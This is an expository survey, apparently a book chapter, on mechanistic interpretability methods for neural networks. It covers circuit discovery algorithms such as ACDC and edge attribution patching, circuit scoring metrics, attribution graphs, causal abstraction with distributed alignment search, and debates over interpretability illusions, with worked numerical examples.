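Conmy and colleagues noticed that several successful studies had followed the same three steps. Researchers first chose a behaviour, with examples and a way to measure it. They decided how finely to divide the network. Then they patched repeatedly, removing whatever the behaviour did not need. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step.

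The graph has a node for each component, such as an attention head or an MLP. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which all later components read, so edges can run from a component to any later ones, not only to those in the next layer. At the level of detail Conmy and colleagues used, the language model GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. Cutting an edge means giving the later component the earlier one's activation from the contrasting sentence, while other components still receive the original activation.

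ACDC works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every edge in place and go to the output node.
2. Cut one of the node's incoming edges.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full network's, averaged over all the examples. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
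5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.10. If cutting an edge raises the divergence to 0.12, ACDC removes that edge. If cutting the next edge would raise it from 0.12 to 0.40, ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits how much each cut can add to the divergence but not the total, so a thousand cuts that each add 0.01 would add 10. The order of the cuts can also matter. When either of two edges is enough to preserve the behaviour, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other.

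In 2023, ACDC was a large advance over manual work. When the task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's edges, all of which people had already found by hand. But the algorithm was sensitive to its settings. On two tiny networks compiled from known programs, it performed poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrasting inputs and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The language-model tests were also scored against circuits that people had found, so a correct edge that everyone had missed would have counted as a mistake.

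### Estimating the effects with gradients

According to Méloux and colleagues, measuring each edge's effect exactly takes two runs of the network per example. With 32,000 edges and 100 examples, that is 6.4 million runs, so most current methods estimate the effects instead.

For each edge, edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between the activations on the two sentences by the gradient, which is how sensitive the output measure is to a tiny change in the activation. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all edges.

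This estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. The activation is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the contrasting one, so patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP estimates that patching has no effect.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.3. Multiplying by the difference of 3 gives an effect of 0.9, which is close to the true value, but computing it takes ten backward passes.

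A newer method, RelP, needs only one. It treats some of the network's non-linear operations as fixed at their values for the current input, including how much each attention head attends to each token. This makes the gradient much less noisy, but leaves out any influence a neuron has by changing where a head attends. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find their 200-neuron circuit for verbs. They selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit in the original network on 40 other pairs, so errors in the approximation could have led them to choose poor neurons but could not have inflated the final score.

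Neurons again gave small circuits when the search compared each activation with zero instead of with its value on a contrasting sentence. This removes the need for a human hypothesis about which contrast to use, which helps because for many behaviours nobody knows what a good contrast would be. A person still had to specify which two verb forms to compare.

In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

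### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues calculate circuit faithfulness as follows:

circuit faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

Each term is an average logit difference. "Full" is measured on the intact network, "circuit" on the network with everything outside the circuit replaced by average activations, and "ablated" on the network with everything replaced. If the circuit scores 3.3, the ablated network 0.5 and the full network 4.0, circuit faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8.

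A circuit can get a perfect score despite large errors on individual sentences, because the metric averages over sentences before dividing. Suppose the full network scores 4 and the ablated network scores 0.5 on each of two sentences. A circuit that scores 7.5 on the first sentence and 0.5 on the second averages 4, so its circuit faithfulness is 1, even though it does no better than the ablated network on the second sentence.

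Completeness is the reverse test, which replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. It uses the same formula, but with the remaining network's score instead of the circuit's, and the best value is 0. If the remaining network scores 1.9, completeness is 1.4/3.5, or 0.4. The rest of the network can still produce 40% of the behaviour, either because the circuit omits something or because the network has a second mechanism. The 200-neuron circuit was nearly perfect on this measure too.

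*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found problems with the definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality from the original study of the indirect-object task. Under these definitions, removing components makes some incomplete circuits complete, and some circuits count as faithful, complete and minimal even though smaller circuits also meet all three definitions.

Minimality means that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary, but there are several ways to make this precise. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components:

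- v1 equals x2
- v2 and v3 both equal x1
- v4 and v5 are both 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise
- v6 is always 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The identical pairs cancel, so the output always equals x2. A circuit works if it gives this output for all inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six |
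| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v1 |

A search that removes one component at a time would remove only v6, whatever order it used, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. It would therefore return five components when one is enough. The last two circuits in the table are both always correct but share no components, so even a perfect and subset-minimal circuit need not be unique.

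### Graphs over learned features

The circuits discussed so far describe how a network handles a whole task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead try to explain a single output on a single prompt. They use learned features as the variables and call their diagrams attribution graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues build on the transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied to circuit analysis. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wider layer in which only a few features are active. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

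Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

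After these changes, features affect one another linearly. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from times a fixed weight, and the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input. In one example, the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", a fictional organisation, and completed "N" with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the last three words, through features for that word's initial, to features that promote "DAG". Nobody had to propose this mechanism in advance, though people named the features and grouped similar ones.

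A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues use the pruned graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

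The graphs omit three things that can be essential:

- *Why a head attends where it does.* If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by looking for what followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one.
- *Whatever the features fail to reproduce.* When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.
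- *Features that stay silent.* Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. A suppressed feature is inactive, so by default it doesn't appear in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They concede that having to guess which inactive features matter reduces the method's main advantage, which is letting people explore without a hypothesis.

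Cross-layer features can also skip steps. Suppose the original network uses A to compute B in one layer, then B to compute C in a later one. A single cross-layer feature for A can supply the outputs of both layers directly, which takes fewer active features than representing B separately. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the sparsity penalty rewards this shortcut, which makes the omissions systematic. Other groups have nevertheless taken up the approach, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public tools that produce attribution graphs for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

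### Connections that do not help the model

An attribution graph explains one prompt. Reading the mechanism directly from the network's weights would be more general, because the weights are the same for all prompts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they turned to single prompts mainly because some large weights between features appear to serve no purpose.

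In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to get a "virtual weight" for every direct connection between its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. All of these connections, about 331 million, pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so training cannot adjust them independently, and strengthening a useful connection can strengthen a useless one.

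For example, to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to follow the token "IN" with "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Anyone who inferred the mechanism from the largest weights would have included this connection and might also have made up an explanation for it.

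Turner and colleagues therefore measured two other properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises without it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", while the weight to "E" ranked second.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 but still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Filtering alone therefore did not produce a graph a person could read, even for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same network would look sparser with better-chosen variables.

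### How much a circuit depends on the settings

Even when the search is fully automatic, a person chooses the behaviour, the examples of it, the contrasting inputs, the replacement value, the score and the cutoff. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests showed how much the examples matter. Méloux and colleagues varied the other choices too, using EAP and related methods on three small language models and three standard tasks.

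Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. When they resampled the examples 100 times and repeated the search, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 edges with this overlap would share about 14. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 0.8. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But the difference is puzzling, because two new sets of prompts should normally differ at least as much as two resamples of one set.

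Some of the variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching effect across inputs was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent examples would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean for exact patching and a little over 10% for EAP. That is small for a strong edge, but it can change whether an edge near the cutoff is included.

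Changing the method had larger effects. On the years task, one setting summed each edge's scores across examples and replaced activations with averages. Another took the median score and replaced activations with those from contrasting prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The maximum possible overlap for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. Both circuits disagreed with the full network on about 20% of prompts, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

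On the indirect-object task, two settings gave circuits that had only one edge in common. This is weaker evidence of a problem with the idea of a circuit, because every circuit found for that task failed to match the network on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect failed searches to find similar circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They also note that their measure treats all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its peripheral edges change. Instability also doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more data or a better estimate might remove some of it.

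### What researchers can prove about a circuit

All these scores come from a finite set of inputs, so a circuit could match the network on every tested input and fail on a slightly different one. Hadad and colleagues use two kinds of guarantee to rule this out for small networks.

The first guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's for every input within a chosen distance of the examples. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. They then run a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole continuous region of inputs. The second guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with any set of values they could take on inputs from that region.

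The tests used small image-recognition networks from the verification literature, where the circuits had roughly 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met the input guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, while those found with the verifier always met it. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 filters compared with 16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But each search took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and the second guarantee took about 90 minutes. Current verifiers cannot handle leading language models. Even where they work, a person chooses the examples, the distance and the tolerance, and the proof applies only within that region.

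Finding the smallest circuit is a separate difficulty. A graph with 32,000 edges has 2^32,000 possible subgraphs, too many to check. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, many versions of the search are intractable in the worst case, even for approximate answers. Particular networks may be easier. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) has a stronger result, but it is less relevant because it concerns models of biological circuits that are hard even to simulate, whereas one pass through a language model is easy to compute.

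Weaker goals can take little computation to reach. Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search by Adolfi and colleagues that finds a quasi-minimal circuit among 32,000 edges in about 15 tests. The search orders the edges, then repeatedly halves the interval containing the point where removing one more edge breaks the circuit. The resulting circuit can still contain thousands of unnecessary edges.

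A stronger result holds if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Removing components one at a time then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. In the toy network, v1 works alone, but adding v2 breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, requiring both guarantees at once rules this out.

The same property also gives a lower limit on a circuit's size. The first step is to find groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Any working circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group. Finding that set is NP-complete, but existing solvers often succeed in practice. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search returned a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have met both guarantees.

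## Testing a proposed algorithm against a network

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what they compute. To find out, researchers often propose an algorithm and test it by searching for where the network carries it out, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Only the search is automatic, and a sufficiently powerful search can make a wrong hypothesis look right.

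### When a network carries out an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Adding b and c first would give the same answers, so we can't distinguish the two proposals by checking the network's sums. They differ only in what they predict when someone changes the intermediate value.

Causal abstraction makes this into a definition. Let τ be a function that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in a chosen set, two routes lead to the same result:

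- Intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate its state with τ.
- Translate first, make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and let the algorithm finish.

In symbols, τ(N_i(x)) = A_ω(i)(x), where N_i(x) is the network's state on input x after intervention i, τ maps that state to a state of the algorithm, and A_ω(i)(x) is the algorithm's state on the same input after the matching intervention ω(i). For example, if overwriting certain activations corresponds to setting S to 3, and c is 1, both sides of the equation must give a sum of 4.

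The definition limits which details a description can drop. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this limit the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values cannot share a high-level value if their effects differ. Total cholesterol breaks this condition because it combines HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, with LDL, which raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one increases. In the adding network, the activations for a = 1, b = 2 and for a = 0, b = 3 both have to count as S = 3, so swapping one set for the other must not change the sum.

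### Swapping a value between two runs

Nobody knows in advance which activations stand for S = 3, so researchers copy them from a run in which S should be 3. This is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but the algorithm predicts exactly what the output should become. Take (4, 4, 1) as the base input and (1, 2, 5) as the source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives S = 3.
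2. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 3. The output changes from 9 to 3 + 1 = 4.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly carry S.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the saved ones, and check whether the output is 4.

If the output is not 4, its value may show what the activations carry instead:

| What the activations carry | Output after the swap |
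|---|---|
| a + b | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| a alone | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| b + c | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| The whole sum | 8 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

A single swap could succeed by luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. IIA needs a baseline because some swaps succeed even at a location that has no effect on the output. For example, if the source has a = 5 and b = 3, S is still 8, so the algorithm predicts no change. On a task with only two answers, such a location can score about 50%.

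### Learning where the variable lies

Overwriting whole units works only if the network stores S in units that hold nothing else. Suppose instead that one layer has two units, h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and the output is h₁. The activations are (9, 7) on the base and (8, −2) on the source. Copying h₁ from the source gives an output of 8, and copying h₂ leaves it at 9. The algorithm predicts 4, so neither copy gives the predicted output, even though the network represents S.

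S lies along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, and a researcher can copy only that part of the state:

new h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v = (9, 7) − (5, 5) = (4, 2)

The output is now 4, and c has kept its base value of 1.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions. DAS trains a rotation of the layer's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. For each pair of inputs, it rotates the activations from both runs, copies a few coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the network more likely to produce the output the algorithm predicts. The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables.

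DAS found perfect alignments in two early experiments, on judging whether objects are equal and whether one word entails another. The entailment experiment also showed that a perfect alignment does not rule out a simpler explanation. The part of the state that seemed to represent entailment broke down further into parts that represented the identities of the words, so later layers may have computed the relation from those.

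### An application to a language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt told the model to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, and the model answered correctly 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

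| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Some swaps test more than whether the source's answer transfers to the base. Suppose the base input is a price of $1 with a range of $2 to $7, and the source input is a price of $9.50 with a range of $3 to $8. Neither price is in its range, so both answers are no. But the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound, so copying "above the lower bound" from the source should change the base's answer to yes.

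Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two bounds. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the first leaves the upper check unspecified. Each score is the best across several layers, many token positions and three training runs, which raises all the scores somewhat. The low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones, because a rotation could miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could find only algorithms they had thought to test. Methods that learn the algorithm from data try to remove this limit.

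The alignments generalized well to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where its IIA was 0.95. The two-bound algorithm still reached 0.83 with unrelated text before the prompt, or with "True" and "False" as the answers.

### A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation, and a rotation may be too limited. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. It might seem better to search over all invertible functions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this would make the test meaningless. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for interventions that copy values from other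 runs:

- The possible inputs are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
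- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if activations have unlimited precision. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce nearly any token in practice.

The adding example shows the idea of the proof. Each input produces different activations at a layer, so those activations identify the input. An alignment map can therefore re-encode them so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. We'll call one of these coordinates S and another the spare.

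1. On the base, both coordinates hold a code for (4, 4, 1). On the source, both hold a code for (1, 2, 5).
2. Swapping S produces a mixed pair, with (1, 2, 5) in one coordinate and (4, 4, 1) in the other. No input produces this pair by itself, so whoever constructs the map is free to choose which activations it stands for.
3. The two codes are enough to work out the algorithm's answer, which is 4. Choose activations from which the network's remaining layers output 4. The third assumption guarantees that some exist.
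4. Repeat this for every mixed pair, choosing different activations each time so that the map stays invertible. These never run out, because the mixed pairs are countable and the activations that lead to any given output are not.

The network now passes every swap, whether or not it ever computes a + b, because the map has become a lookup table for the algorithm's predictions. One could support the rival proposal that the network computes b + c in the same way, by choosing activations that lead to 11 in the third step.

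The proof assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, and building one this way requires complete information about the network and its inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training can find a misleading map.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

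Sutter and colleagues first studied a small network that receives four objects and decides whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). One candidate algorithm compares x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then compares the results. With linear maps, its IIA dropped sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest where the network handles the comparisons. With non-linear maps, which were small invertible neural networks, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the IIA was over 80% with the most complex map.

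The search failed for an algorithm that stores the first object as its intermediate variable. The algorithm's score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network preserved the object's identity but that the map was too small to extract it.

The next experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded which of the two names the sentence repeats. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. The largest began to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

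The theorem does not cover these cases because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The score is probably perfect because random layers preserve enough information about the sentence for the map to learn the task itself. The algorithm would then be in the map rather than in the network.

### Ruling out trivial alignments

The simplest safeguard is to allow only linear maps. This is sensible if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, but a high IIA does not establish that it does. Linear maps are also quite flexible. The rotation for Alpaca is a matrix with 16.8 million entries, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

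Another option is to penalise complexity, so that a simple map with a good score ranks above an elaborate one with a perfect score. The Pythia results give this some support, since simpler maps succeeded as training progressed. But nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from activations disputed the same question earlier and never settled it.

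Testing on new inputs worked best. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear one did reasonably well. The test therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without assuming linearity, though only for one task and one model size. Wu and colleagues had a similar result with an untrained model of Alpaca's design, where DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Its IIA fell to 0% on their new prompts.

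Even a good set of new inputs can share a pattern that hides an error. Suppose a network computes 2a + c and ignores b, but every test input has a = b. The hypothesis that the network computes S = a + b and adds c passes every test. On (4, 4, 1) the network outputs 9, and after a swap with (3, 3, 2) it outputs 7, both as predicted. The hypothesis fails on (1, 2, 5), where it predicts 8 and the network outputs 7.

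One could keep the hypothesis by restricting it to inputs where a = b. It would then predict the outputs correctly but still wrongly describe b as a cause. More swaps of the same kind would not reveal the error, whereas changing b alone would, but only if someone thought to try it.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

A linear map can also mislead when the network does solve the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network copies a number x to its output by computing

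h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose x is 1 on the base and 5 on the source. Patching h₃ correctly changes the output to 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output to 5, even though it leaves h₃ unchanged. The source and base differ along this direction only because of the disconnected unit h₁, but the patch splits the difference between h₁ and the dormant unit h₂. This changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

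Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to choose the other name. An MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. They trained a DAS direction there and measured how far patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

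- The learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%.
- Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the preference, by 8%.
- After they removed the direction's disconnected part, what remained reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

The effect of a direction in the residual stream shrank much less under a similar check. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the check and 127.5% after it. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in MLPs because they contain so many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later layers.

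In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's representations, since activations can vary naturally along disconnected directions. They also question the GPT-2 evidence, because patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far patching shifts the model toward the other answer, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three shifts of the size they observed would flip it.

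The reply also argues that the test for illusions rejects h₃, the direction that obviously carries x. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, this vector has a length of about 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues' test uses directions of length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, so h₃ passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the toy network has a single output that depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the network is too small for this test to separate the two cases. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the toy network's distinction between directions artificial, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles.

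The GPT-2 results are more informative. The patch does change the output, as the reply maintains. But if the MLP normally passed on the name's position, copying all of its activations should also have reduced the preference, and it didn't. The remaining possibility is that the MLP contains two opposing effects that cancel, like those that mislead causal discovery algorithms. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every such MLP would contain a cancelling pair. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

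### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison between patching part of a state and patching all of it into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

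Directions found by DAS often have a larger effect than copying the entire state. On a movie-review task in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned in the state just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state did. To a first approximation, the rest of the state must have moved the answer the opposite way by twice the whole state's effect. In another published result, a direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

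Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual training objective for DAS, cross-entropy. It rewards any further increase in the probability of the desired answer, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally offset. They changed only the objective, making its target the effect of replacing the whole input. Most of the excess then disappeared across fourteen models just before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input.

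In most of the locations tested inside the network, copying the direction that distributed alignment search (DAS) found with the usual objective had a larger effect than copying the whole state. These included some locations where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide this difference because it counts only whether the answer flips. If copying the whole state is enough to flip an answer, a direction with three times the effect still counts as one successful swap.

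## Learning the algorithm without proposing one

Even a good test requires someone to propose an algorithm first. One alternative is to learn the algorithm's variables and connections from measurements of the network. Another is to have an AI agent propose explanations.

### Factors shared by many neurons

Saulus and colleagues' method, unsupervised causal abstraction discovery, assumes that many low-level variables have similar roles. If dozens of neurons respond to the same things and affect the same later neurons, one hidden factor can summarise what they pass on. In the method's model, variables affect one another only through such factors, and each factor is an exact function of the variables that feed into it.

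Suppose that neurons A, B and C come before neurons D, E and F. The connection matrix has a 1 wherever the neuron in the row affects the neuron in the column:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can explain all seven effects, and we can find them in three steps:

1. Look for minimal rows, which are rows that do not contain all the 1s of a smaller row. A and C qualify, but B's row contains both of theirs. So one factor affects D and E, and the other affects E and F.
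2. Do the same for the columns. D and F qualify. D's column shows that A and B feed into one factor, and F's shows that B and C feed into the other.
3. Match the two sides. The factor that affects D must be the one that A and B feed into, and the factor that affects F must be the one that B and C feed into.

With semicolons between rows, the factorisation is

[1 0; 1 1; 0 1] ∘ [1 1 0; 0 1 1] = [1 1 0; 1 1 1; 0 1 1]

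The first matrix shows which neurons feed into each factor, and the second shows which neurons each factor affects. The multiplication is Boolean, so an entry is 1 if at least one factor connects the two neurons. B affects E through both factors, but the entry is still 1.

These steps work because each factor has variables tied to it alone. A feeds only into the first factor and D depends only on that factor, while C and F play the same roles for the second. Saulus and colleagues call such variables anchors and prove that if every factor has an anchor on each side, the factorisation is unique apart from the order of the factors. Nobody has to know the anchors in advance, because they are always the minimal rows and columns.

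Some systems don't have anchors on both sides. Suppose A affected only E and F, B only D and F, and C only D and E. Three factors could explain this in two ways: each could take input from one neuron and affect two, or take input from two and affect one. Both versions fit the matrix, and neither has anchors on both sides. Saulus and colleagues consider anchors fairly plausible in large systems, and give the example of marker genes that identify a single type of cell. Their assumption is also weaker than the common requirement that each low-level variable belong to only one high-level variable. B violates that requirement in the first example.

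### From connections to a causal model

The connection matrix must be learned from data. Saulus and colleagues assume causal sufficiency, the Markov condition and the faithfulness condition. They also adapt an earlier result to say that only one graph fits the data if every factor has at least two inputs, which is too strong as stated. Suppose W and X feed into a factor that affects Y, while W, X and Y feed into a second factor that affects Z. Reversing the arrow from Y to Z leaves the same links and the same colliders, so the two graphs are Markov equivalent. The anchor assumption excludes this example, and setting Y would also reveal the arrow's direction. In a neural network, the order of the layers already gives this direction.

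Even the right connections don't fully determine the values of the factors. If the first factor computes a + 2b from the activations of A and B, it could also compute 10(a + 2b) + 3, if the equations for D and E change to match. In general, any reversible function of a factor could replace it in this way. But Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, only its scale and zero point are undetermined.

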